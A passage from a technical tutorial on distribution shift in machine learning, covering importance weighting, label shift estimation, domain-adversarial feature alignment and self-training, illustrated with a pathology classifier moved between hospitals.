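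Even with overlap, large weights waste data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labeled patches, 900 of them ordinary and 100 fatty, and the new hospital's patches are 10% ordinary and 90% fatty. Each ordinary patch gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and each fatty patch gets 0.9/0.1 = 9. A standard measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average about as precisely:

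n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 1/81 + 100 × 81) ≈ 123

So the weighted data have an effective sample size of about 123 patches. If only 10 of the 1,000 source patches had been fatty, it would be about 12. Lipton and colleagues note that the bias of unweighted training can be preferable to the high variance of weighted training.

In practice, the developer must also estimate the weights. One way is to train a second classifier to distinguish target inputs from source inputs, using equal numbers of each. If s(x) is its estimated probability that x came from the target, then s(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and so w(x) = s(x)/(1 − s(x)). This works best when many of these probabilities are far from 0 and 1. On tissue slides, few would be, because the hospital is so easy to identify. Most source patches would then have weights close to zero, and a few would have enormous weights.

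A wrong assumption can make reweighting fail completely. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, with numbers added here, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels are negative between 0.7 and 0.9 and positive elsewhere. The classifier labels every input below a threshold positive and the rest negative. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which gives 10% error. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.

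The learner has the same data whether the target labels follow the source rule or the labels in that region have flipped to negative. If they follow the source rule, they are all positive, so the source-only classifier gets every one wrong, while reweighting moves the threshold to 1 and gets every one right. If they have flipped, the results are reversed.

Covariate shift does not always require reweighting. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, cite a result that training on source data alone is efficient with enough data if the model has a fixed number of parameters and can represent the true relationship. Weights matter more when the model is too simple to represent that relationship, because they determine where its unavoidable errors fall.

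For more flexible models, Weill and Wang instead use the target inputs to choose how strongly to regularize, or how much to penalize complicated functions. They train candidate models on half of the source data and a separate, lightly regularized model on the other half. They then compare the candidates on target inputs, using the separate model's predicted probabilities in place of labels. This method avoids estimating q(x)/p(x), and it beat both source-only training and importance weighting in their experiments. Its guarantees still require covariate shift and overlap, and they apply to kernel methods, which are much easier to analyze than deep networks.

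### Why large networks can ignore the weights

Weights affect a model by changing which errors it avoids, but a large network can often fit every training example, leaving no errors to trade off.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is slightly inflated because each of those models was a majority vote over nine runs. Even so, the weights seem to have mattered no more than the random starting point.

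A short calculation shows why. Let m be an example's margin, which is positive if the classifier is right and grows with its confidence, and suppose the loss is e^(−m). The usual cross-entropy loss behaves almost identically when m is large. Giving the example a weight w changes its loss to

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 9 is therefore equivalent to subtracting ln 9 ≈ 2.2 from the margin. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up its outputs, so the margins keep growing and a fixed offset of 2.2 matters less and less. For a linear classifier, the boundary converges to the one farthest from the nearest examples of each class, which does not depend on the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a formal account of how the effect of the weights fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

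*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that these negative results had all involved losses that shrink exponentially with the margin. If the loss shrinks like m^(−a) instead, a weight w divides the margin by w^(1/a), an effect that does not fade as margins grow. But changing the loss does not always help. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) reports that a linear model with 784 parameters, trained with squared loss on six images of digits, reached the same parameters with and without weights. The paper also proves that weighted and ordinary training converge to the same point for linear models and sufficiently wide networks.

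Regularization can restore some of the effect of reweighting. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters did so, as did batch normalization (rescaling a network's internal values using the current batch of inputs), but dropout (randomly switching off units) did not. The effect of a weight then depends on the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty, which is awkward in practice. The 2022 paper proves that unless the penalty is large enough to lower training performance significantly, the model will still end up close to the unweighted one.

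Stopping training early is another option. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on two digit classes with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network separated the two common classes by step 40 but did not separate the two rare ones until step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace, with balanced progress by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without weights reaches the same endpoint, so weighting helps only if training stops before then.

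Weights should also matter more for small models that cannot fit every example. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies this case in networks where only the last layer is retrained.

### Estimating class proportions from predictions

Under label shift, an example's weight depends only on its class: w(y) = q(y)/p(y). The developer knows p(y) from the source labels but has no target labels to calculate q(y). Lipton and colleagues showed how to recover q(y) from the predictions of almost any classifier.

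Let ŷ be the classifier's prediction. It depends only on the input, so if p(x|y) is the same in both distributions, p(ŷ|y) is too. The classifier will still recognize the same share of tumors and raise false alarms on the same share of normal patches. The rate of each prediction on the target is then

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y), summed over the classes y

The developer can measure q(ŷ) by running the classifier on unlabeled target inputs. The developer can measure p(ŷ|y) from the classifier's confusion matrix on held-out source data, which records how often it predicts each class for inputs of each true class. With k classes, this gives k linear equations in k unknowns, which the developer can solve by inverting the matrix.

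With two classes, let π be the true share of tumor patches and r the share that the classifier labels "tumor". Sensitivity is the share of tumor patches that it catches, and specificity is the share of normal patches that it correctly clears. Then

r = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

π = (r − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.8, and the classifier labels 27% of the new hospital's patches "tumor". The estimated prevalence is (0.27 − 0.2)/0.7 = 10%. The raw rate of 27% is far too high because most of the positive predictions are false alarms.

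The method works only if label shift holds, every target class appears in the source data, and the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible unless sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, in which case the classifier's predictions carry no information about the label. Even when the matrix is invertible, a weak classifier magnifies errors because the method divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is then small. In the example, an error of one point in r changes the estimate by 1.4 points. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the same error would change the estimate by 10 points.

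Lipton and colleagues prove a general version for k classes, n labeled source examples and m unlabeled target examples. With high probability, for some constant C,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C/σ²) (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here ŵ is the vector of estimated weights, and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. σ is near zero when the classifier can barely tell some classes apart. The formula does not include the number of pixels in the input. By contrast, an older method that matched the inputs themselves was too slow for Lipton and colleagues to run on more than about 8,000 examples.

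The formula can also give impossible estimates. If the classifier labeled only 15% of patches "tumor", the estimated prevalence would be −7%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, which is reasonable for a rare class in a small sample. In a large sample, a clearly negative estimate is evidence that the classifier's error rates have changed and that label shift does not hold.

They also used the equations to test whether any correction is needed. Under the three conditions, the class proportions have changed if and only if the distribution of predictions has, and predictions are much easier to compare than images. When shifts are occasional, they suggest correcting the classifier only after the test detects one, because an unnecessary correction can make the classifier worse.

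### Moving the decision threshold

Once the developer has an estimate of the target proportions, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability for each input without any retraining:

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · q(y)/p(y)

If a classifier is trained on data with 50% tumor and used where prevalence is 10%, this multiplies the odds of tumor by (0.1/0.5)/(0.9/0.5) = 1/9. A patch is then more likely tumor than normal only if its original odds were above 9 to 1, so the decision threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.9. For any target prevalence π, a calibrated classifier trained on balanced classes needs a threshold of 1 − π. The unadjusted classifier in the example would be right on 81% of the new hospital's patches, which is worse than the 90% from labeling every patch "normal".

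A threshold of 0.9 gives the highest accuracy, but a clinic may care more about missed tumors than false alarms. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) uses the likelihood ratio p(x|tumor)/p(x|normal), which stays the same when prevalence or costs change. The best threshold for this ratio is the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed tumor, multiplied by the ratio of normal to tumor patches. If missing a tumor is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors cancel at 10% prevalence, and the threshold on the original probability returns to 0.5.

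The correction is only as good as the assumption that the classifier's error rates are unchanged. Suppose the new hospital's scanner has reduced specificity from 0.8 to 0.7 without anyone noticing:

| True prevalence | True specificity | Predicted "tumor" | Estimated prevalence | Chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 55% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 27% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 36% | 23% | 0.77 |
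| 23% | 0.8 | 36% | 23% | 0.77 |

In the third row, the extra false alarms look like extra tumors, so the estimated prevalence is more than double the true prevalence. The last two rows have the same rate of positive predictions, so we can't tell from that rate alone whether the scanner got worse or tumors became more common.

Richer features can sometimes show that the label shift assumption is wrong. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source examples by the estimated class proportions and checking whether their features then match those of the target inputs. A clear mismatch would rule out the assumption, but a match is weaker evidence for it, because the target labels could still differ in ways that leave the inputs unchanged.

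### The maximum-likelihood alternative

A confusion matrix counts a patch with a 51% probability of tumor and one with a 99% probability as the same prediction. Maximum likelihood uses the probabilities themselves. Under label shift, each target input has probability

q(x) = Σ p(x|y) q(y) = p(x) Σ [p(y|x)/p(y)] q(y)

The factor p(x) does not depend on the unknown proportions, so the best estimate of q(y) is the one that maximizes

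Σ log Σ [p(y|x)/p(y)] q(y)

where the outer sum is over target inputs and the inner sum is over classes. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that this function is concave, so a search cannot get stuck at an inferior local peak.

They used an algorithm that Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002. It starts from the source proportions, adjusts every prediction by Bayes' rule, averages the adjusted predictions to get new proportions, and repeats. Suppose the classifier with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 outputs only two probabilities, 82% for patches it labels "tumor" and 11% for the rest. If it labels 27% of patches "tumor", the estimated prevalence falls from 50% to 30%, then 22%, then 17%, and eventually settles at 10%. The confusion matrix gives the same answer because this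 classifier's probabilities contain no information beyond its labels. Simply averaging the original predictions would give 30%, which is too high.

The method needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the patches given an 80% probability of tumor contain tumor. Neural networks' probabilities often aren't calibrated. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw scores by one number. Alexandari and colleagues found that this left the average probabilities for some classes too high or too low, and that adding a separate offset for each class fixed most of the problem. With that calibration, maximum likelihood outperformed confusion-matrix methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR images and photos of diabetic eye disease.

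*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains the advantage: the confusion-matrix method is roughly equivalent to maximum likelihood with very coarse calibration, which discards information.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes a method that updates the estimated class proportions after each new input. It beat existing maximum-likelihood methods on digits and CIFAR-10. It still assumes that the inputs within each class are unchanged, so a worse scanner could make its estimates wrong too.

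### RLSbench: when class proportions and appearance both change

To test adaptation methods under relaxed label shift, Garg and colleagues built *RLSbench* from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including the four BREEDS tasks and the tumor and satellite tasks from WILDS. These datasets already contained changes in appearance but little change in class proportions, so they resampled the target data to create changes in proportions ranging from none to severe. They then compared 13 adaptation methods by training more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs of source and target distributions.

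The adaptation methods often beat source-only training when class proportions changed little, but most did worse than source-only training when the proportions changed severely. The exception was Noisy Student, a form of self-training. The methods that did worse included other self-training methods, test-time adaptation, and methods that align source and target features, which can force different classes together when class proportions differ between source and target. Methods designed for changes in both proportions and appearance also often did worse than source-only training.

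The fix that Garg and colleagues tested works with almost any adaptation method and has two parts:

1. **Resampling during training.** The developer samples the source data so that every class is equally common. Before each pass through the data, the current model predicts labels for the target inputs, and the developer samples those inputs so that the predicted classes are equally common too. The adaptation method then trains on two sets with roughly matching proportions.
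2. **Reweighting after training.** The developer estimates the true target proportions with a label shift estimator, multiplies the model's output for each class by the estimated proportion, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Resampling lets the adaptation method deal mainly with the change in appearance, and reweighting then adjusts the balanced classifier to the actual class proportions. Because reweighting changes the outputs directly, training cannot undo its effect, even in a large network.

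When class proportions changed a lot, the correction often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points. When they didn't change, it moved accuracy by less than half a point overall. Resampling helped consistently, but reweighting slightly hurt Noisy Student and two test-time methods when the proportions had barely changed, probably because errors in the estimated proportions outweighed the benefit of correcting for so small a change. With the correction, FixMatch, a self-training method, did best on images, a feature-alignment method did best on tables, and source-only training with reweighted outputs did best on text.

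The success of the reweighting step is somewhat surprising because the estimators assume that appearance has not changed, and in *RLSbench* it has. In the specificity example, the estimate of 23% is badly wrong, but it is still closer to the true prevalence of 10% than the training value of 50% is. On images and tables, adapted classifiers also produced better estimates than source-only ones, which suggests that reducing the effect of the appearance change makes the label shift assumption more nearly true. Using the true proportions still gave better results. Garg and colleagues created the changes in proportions artificially, so the results show how methods respond to such changes but not how often a deployed system will encounter them.

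### Weaker assumptions and a little more information

One response to these failures is to make weaker assumptions. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the class proportions change by different amounts for different values of chosen features z, such as a patient's age or treatment. It assumes that the remaining features x keep the same distribution given the label y and z, so p(x|y, z) is fixed while p(y|z) changes. This would suit the hospital where more patients receive chemotherapy and tumors become more common, as long as the records show who was treated and the source data include treated patients. It would not help with a new scanner that affects every patient's images.

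Even when label shift holds exactly, no estimator can always recover the class proportions from unlabeled data. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, notes that the problem is well-posed only if the distributions of inputs within each class are linearly independent. If one kind of tissue looked exactly like an even mixture of two others, no amount of unlabeled data could show whether that kind or the other two had become more common.

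A medical study gives some idea of how much correcting for proportions adds when appearance also changes. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Adaptation from FDG to PSMA PET/CT for 3D Lesion Detection*, adapted a cancer detector from scans with one radioactive tracer to scans with another. The new tracer highlights different tissue, and patients scanned with it have more small lesions. The detector's average precision was 0.225 before adaptation and 0.582 after ordinary self-training on the unlabeled scans. It reached 0.613 when they also estimated the sizes and number of lesions in the new scans and chose pseudo-labels to match. Fine-tuning on labeled scans from the new tracer gave 0.729.

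The correction therefore closed about a fifth of the gap that self-training left. The exact size of that gain is uncertain with only 74 test scans, but most of the improvement clearly came from adapting to the new appearance.

Another response is to collect a small amount of information about the target labels. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, argue that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data. Their method does not assume a particular type. It uses two small sets of target inputs, whose class proportions are known and different, to estimate weights of the form q(x, y)/p(x, y).

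For the hospital with dark and pale patches, this could mean one set of patches from a ward where 30% contain tumor and another from a ward where 10% do. If dark patches are more common in the first ward, the dark patches are the ones that contain tumor. This method requires knowing the two proportions but not labeling any patches.

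## Training features that do not reveal the domain

Reweighting needs source and target inputs to overlap, but patches from two hospitals with different stains barely do. If a network computed features that kept cell shape and dropped color, patches from both hospitals could have similar features, and a classifier trained at one hospital might work at the other. Alignment methods train a network to give source and target inputs nearly the same distribution of features. Such features are called "domain-invariant" because they do not reveal which domain an input came from.

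### The argument for alignment

The usual justification is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It is the inequality from the discussion of impossibility theorems, with the middle term halved:

err_q(h) ≤ err_p(h) + ½ d(p, q) + λ

As before, λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier achieves. Half the divergence, ½d, is the largest gap between how often two classifiers disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs, so it lies between 0 and 1.

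To prove the bound, let h* be the best single classifier for both domains. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

To estimate the divergence, the developer trains a domain classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its error rate is ε, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε). An error rate of 50% gives a divergence of 0, and one of 10% gives 1.6. At 1.6, the bound allows a target error of 80% or more, so it is useless as a guarantee. The estimate can be too low if the domain classifier is too simple to find the differences that matter.

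The case for alignment then goes as follows:

1. Target error is at most the source error, plus half the divergence, plus λ.
2. A network can learn features that make both the source error and the divergence small.
3. λ is small when the classifier uses those features.
4. Therefore, the target error is small.

The weak point is the claim about λ, which developers cannot check without target labels.

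### How DANN and CORAL align features

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned the bound into a training method called DANN. The network has three parts. A feature encoder turns each input into a representation, a class head predicts the label from that representation, and a domain classifier predicts from the same representation whether the input came from the source or the target. With parameters θ_f, θ_y and θ_d for the three parts, the objective is

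E = L_class(θ_f, θ_y) − α L_domain(θ_f, θ_d)

L_class is the average loss on source labels, L_domain is the domain classifier's loss on source and target inputs, and α sets the strength of alignment. Training adjusts θ_f and θ_y to minimize E and θ_d to maximize it. The domain classifier therefore gets better at separating the domains, while the encoder changes to make separating them harder.

In Ganin and colleagues' image experiments, half of each batch was labeled source images and half was unlabeled target images. With step size η, the encoder's update is

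θ_f ← θ_f − η (∂L_class/∂θ_f − α ∂L_domain/∂θ_f)

A "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the domain classifier supplies the minus sign before α. Without the minus sign, the encoder would learn features that make the domains easier to tell apart. The layer passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so standard software can train the whole network. Ganin and colleagues started α at 0 and gradually raised it to 1, because the domain classifier's signal is noisy at first. After training, the developer discards the domain classifier.

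CORAL, short for correlation alignment, replaces the domain classifier with a fixed formula. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, added this penalty to the classification loss:

L_CORAL = ‖C_p − C_q‖² / (4k²)

Here k is the number of features, C_p and C_q are the covariance matrices of the source and target features, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences between their entries. The penalty is large if, for example, two features rise and fall together at one hospital but not at the other. The original version matches only covariances, while the version that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* also matches the means.

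CORAL is easier to train than DANN, but it measures similarity more crudely. For example, it cannot distinguish a feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability from a standard normal feature, because the two have the same mean and variance. A domain classifier could separate them almost perfectly. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges this limitation.

Both methods need the classification loss. Sun and Saenko point out that a network could bring the CORAL penalty to zero by mapping every input to a single point, which would make the features useless for classification.

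### Where alignment has worked

Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on several shifts between image datasets. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds.

| Source | Target | Source-only accuracy | DANN | Trained with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST digits blended with photos | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Synthetic numbers | Photographed house numbers | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
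| Photographed house numbers | MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
| Synthetic traffic signs | Real traffic signs | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |

With unlabeled images, DANN recovered about two-fifths to four-fifths of the accuracy that target labels would have added. In the first row, the domains differ only in the background and the digits' coloring, so features that ignore those differences should keep most of what the classifier needs.

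DANN failed in the opposite direction, from MNIST to house numbers, where it did not improve on the source-only accuracy of about 25%. Ganin and colleagues suggest this is because a network trained on house numbers already gave the two datasets overlapping features, while one trained on MNIST kept them far apart. Alignment may therefore work best when ordinary training already produces features that partly overlap.

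CORAL's gains were smaller. On six shifts between product photos, webcam images and high-quality camera images of office objects, Sun and Saenko found that it raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%. The largest gain was 4.8 points, from product photos to webcam images. Accuracy had little room to improve on the shifts between webcam and high-quality camera images, because source-only accuracy was already above 95%.

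The results on text are less favorable to the theory. Ganin and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive, using one type of product as the source and another as the target. Averaged over 12 shifts, DANN scored 76.3% and the source-only network 76.1%. They then tried features from a denoising autoencoder, which learns without labels to reconstruct inputs from corrupted copies. These features made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw text did, yet they raised the source-only average to 80.3%. Adding DANN raised it to 81.3%. Target accuracy can therefore improve without a lower divergence. Contrastive pretraining can also produce features that transfer well while leaving the domains distinguishable.

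### Perfect alignment with every target label wrong

Changing the features changes λ, because a classifier can use only the information that the encoder preserves. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) warns that removing information to bring the domains together can add an error that no one can observe. For instance, if tumor cells look different at the new hospital, an encoder might hide which hospital an image came from by dropping the details that identify those cells.

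Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which alignment fails completely. Each input is a single number:

- Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and are positive above −½.
- Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and are positive below 1½.

A classifier that labels everything between −½ and 1½ positive makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0. If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can do better than chance. But source inputs are now positive when their feature is above ½, and target inputs when it is below ½. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier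 with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

The bound still holds, but by aligning the domains the encoder has lowered ½d from 1 to 0 and raised λ from 0 to 1. Unlabeled data can be used to measure d but not λ, so the problem can no longer be detected from them.

An encoder that turned each target input x into 2 − x would have aligned the features just as well, and the source classifier would have made no target errors. Both encoders achieve the same value of DANN's objective, so optimizing it does not favor the good one. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, describe guaranteeing the right alignment as an open problem for all the domain-adversarial methods they knew of.

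A one-dimensional example does not show how often this error occurs in real networks. The successes with digits suggest that training often finds a good alignment, perhaps because similar inputs tend to keep similar features. But low source error and near-chance accuracy from the domain classifier are not evidence that training has found one.

### Alignment when class proportions differ

A mismatch in class proportions causes errors even if the encoder chooses the best possible alignment. Suppose 50% of source patches and 10% of target patches contain tumor. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, the class head must predict "tumor" at the same rate r in both. Its source error is then at least |r − 0.5| and its target error at least |r − 0.1|, so

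err_p + err_q ≥ |r − 0.5| + |r − 0.1| ≥ 0.4

A classifier with no source errors has r = 0.5. Even if it detects every tumor in the target, it must wrongly label 40% of all target patches "tumor". Labeling every patch "normal" would be wrong for only 10% of them.

Wu and colleagues proved that with perfect alignment and no source errors, the target error is at least the difference in class proportions. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment, but it is much looser. For this example, it is only about 0.07 when alignment is perfect. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a similar limit for features that hide a person's demographic group when the groups have different base rates.

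When Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on shifts between digit datasets with different class proportions, target accuracy rose quickly and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the decline to alignment, which is plausible, but the accuracy curve alone doesn't prove it. Ganin and colleagues saw a similar, slight decline on images of office objects, and the decline was worse when they switched the domain classifier off.

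Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of mismatched class proportions more directly in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. They discarded 70% of the source images in half of the classes, so that the source and target proportions differed. DANN then scored 83.2% on the digit tasks. Correcting only the alignment loss for the true class proportions raised accuracy to 94.4%, while correcting only the classification loss raised it to 84.5%. This is strong evidence that aligning mismatched proportions caused most of the avoidable errors.

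### Replies to the counterexamples

Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose a correction, **reweighted alignment**, which weights each source example by q(y)/p(y) before comparing the domains. In the tumor example, tumor patches get a weight of 0.2 and normal patches 1.8, so the weighted source also contains 10% tumor patches and alignment no longer forces any errors. The true weights are unknown in practice, so the method estimates them during training from the confusion matrix and the target predictions, much as Lipton and colleagues do for label shift.

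The method assumes that some representation gives each class the same distribution of features in both domains. This is a weaker assumption than ordinary label shift, because the raw images within a class may still differ between domains. The table below compares reweighted DANN with the original on VisDA, which has synthetic source images and real target images, and on Office-Home, which contains photos and stylized images of everyday objects.

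| Data | Source-only | DANN | Reweighted DANN, estimated weights | Reweighted DANN, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| VisDA, skewed source | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-Home, skewed source | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

Skewing the source removed most of DANN's advantage on VisDA, and reweighting restored most of it. All these scores are somewhat inflated because target labels were used to pick the best point in each training run.

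**Class-conditional alignment** tries to match each class separately. CDAN, a variant of DANN, gives its domain classifier the features multiplied by the predicted class probabilities, so it can compare tumor features with tumor features. On the skewed VisDA task, CDAN scored 60.2% without reweighting and 65.8% with it. But CDAN can align the wrong groups if its class predictions for the target data are wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also proved that the lower bound for mismatched class proportions applies to CDAN.

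Wu and colleagues respond with **relaxed alignment**, which stops penalizing the encoder once no type of feature is more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source. If 50% of source patches and 10% of target patches contain tumor, normal patches are 1.8 times as common in the target, so β must be at least 0.8 to allow a perfect classifier. A larger β allows the error rate to rise more from source to target, because inputs that the classifier gets wrong may be up to 1 + β times as common in the target. Wu and colleagues report better accuracy under label shift and similar accuracy without it.

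Some methods align the domains in only part of the network. *Self-Paced Collaborative and Adversarial Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) argues that adversarial training discards features specific to the target domain. Its method therefore trains the lower layers to keep information about the domain and only the higher layers to remove it.

Correcting for class proportions does not help in Zhao and colleagues' example, because half of the inputs are positive in both domains. The correct weights are therefore all 1, and the bad encoder still aligns the domains perfectly. Ruling out that encoder requires an assumption about which source and target inputs belong together. Wu and colleagues get a guarantee by limiting how much the encoder can stretch distances and by assuming that inputs of the same class are connected and different classes are well separated.

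### Recent evidence

Alignment methods still do well on some benchmarks. *SPA++* (2025), which aligns graphs built from the features of each domain, averaged 62.1% on DomainNet, a large collection of photos, sketches and other images. That was 9.5 points above the best competing method from other researchers, although few methods had results in the same setting.

On graph data, the benefit of adversarial alignment depends on the particular method. *Learning Adaptive Distribution Alignment with Neural Characteristic Function for Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares several methods, including two that use adversarial alignment, on eight shifts between graph datasets. UDAGCN beat a standard graph network on all eight, by 7.5 to 11 points, while DANE, an older method, beat the same network on only three. UDAGCN also has a different architecture, so alignment may not account for its whole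 gain.

*SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that approximate physical simulations, calls alignment methods strong baselines because they usually score within a standard deviation of the best method in large comparisons. The comparisons it cites date from 2019 to 2022 or 2023. Matching other adaptation methods also shows little if those methods barely beat source-only training. In Sagawa and colleagues' tests, DANN beat source-only training on a DomainNet shift from photos to sketches, but neither DANN nor CORAL did on the more realistic shifts in WILDS.

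For medical images, choosing a good model is a large part of the difficulty. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained models with ten adaptation methods, including DANN and CDAN, on shifts between brain MRI datasets and between chest X-ray datasets. Average accuracy was 90.8% when they used target labels to pick the best saved model for each shift, and 81.5% when they used the best existing method for choosing without target labels. They do not report a source-only baseline, so their results show that good adapted models exist but not how much of the accuracy comes from adaptation.

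## Self-training: learning from the model's own predictions

DANN and CORAL make target features resemble source features without deciding which class any target input belongs to, so they can match tumor tissue with normal tissue. Self-training does decide. A model predicts labels for the target inputs, and training then treats those predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true. The basic loop is:

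1. Train a classifier, the teacher, on the labeled source data.
2. Use the teacher to label the target inputs, often dropping its least confident predictions.
3. Train another classifier, the student, on the pseudo-labels, usually along with the source data.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

### Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student

Pseudo-Label, which Lee proposed in 2013, has no separate teacher. The model labels each batch of unlabeled inputs while it is still training, so an input can get a different label each time it comes up. Let q(x) be the model's class probabilities for input x, and ŷ the class with the highest probability. The loss on a batch of m unlabeled inputs is

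(1/m) Σ 1[max q(x) ≥ τ] · (−log q_ŷ(x))

The bracket equals 1 if the model's confidence reaches the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. Lowering this loss mostly makes the model more confident in the labels it already predicts.

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, changed one thing: the label and the loss come from different versions of the same image. A weak augmentation α flips the image or shifts it by up to 12.5%. A strong augmentation A distorts it heavily and blanks out part of it. The full loss is

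L = L_labeled + λ (1/m) Σ 1[max q(α(x)) ≥ τ] · (−log q_ŷ(A(x)))

where ŷ is now the most probable class for the weakly augmented image. Sohn and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and λ = 1 on every dataset except ImageNet. If the model gives a slightly shifted photo a 97% chance of being a dog, it must learn to answer "dog" for the distorted version too. If it gives only 90%, the photo adds nothing to the loss. Few predictions pass the threshold early in training, so the unlabeled data gain influence gradually.

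FixMatch was designed for semi-supervised learning, where there is no distribution shift. With 250 labeled CIFAR-10 images, its error rate was 5.1%, compared with 49.8% for Pseudo-Label. The method requires strong augmentation. When Sohn and colleagues computed the loss on weakly augmented images instead, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Noisy Student uses separate teacher and student models. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained the teacher to convergence before it labeled anything, because a half-trained model makes poor labels. The teacher sees clean images, while the student, which is at least as large, trains with strong augmentation, dropout, and randomly skipped layers. Three rounds with 300 million unlabeled photos raised accuracy from 85.5% to 88.4% on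 ImageNet and from 49.6% to 83.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of photos that existing models often misclassify. The unlabeled photos came from a general collection, so this gain reflects the value of broad data more than that of adapting to a known target.

The noise accounts for most of the benefit. With a smaller network and 130 million unlabeled images, the student beat the supervised baseline by 1.1 points with noise on those images and by 0.3 points without it.

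### Why a model can learn from its own guesses

Pseudo-labels come from the model, so they contain no information about the true labels that the model lacked. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) describes two ways in which self-training can therefore leave the predictions unchanged. If the student's weights can grow without limit, the best student is the teacher with all its weights scaled up, which makes the same predictions. If the pseudo-labels are the teacher's probabilities ("soft" labels) instead of definite classes ("hard" labels), the teacher already fits them as well as possible.

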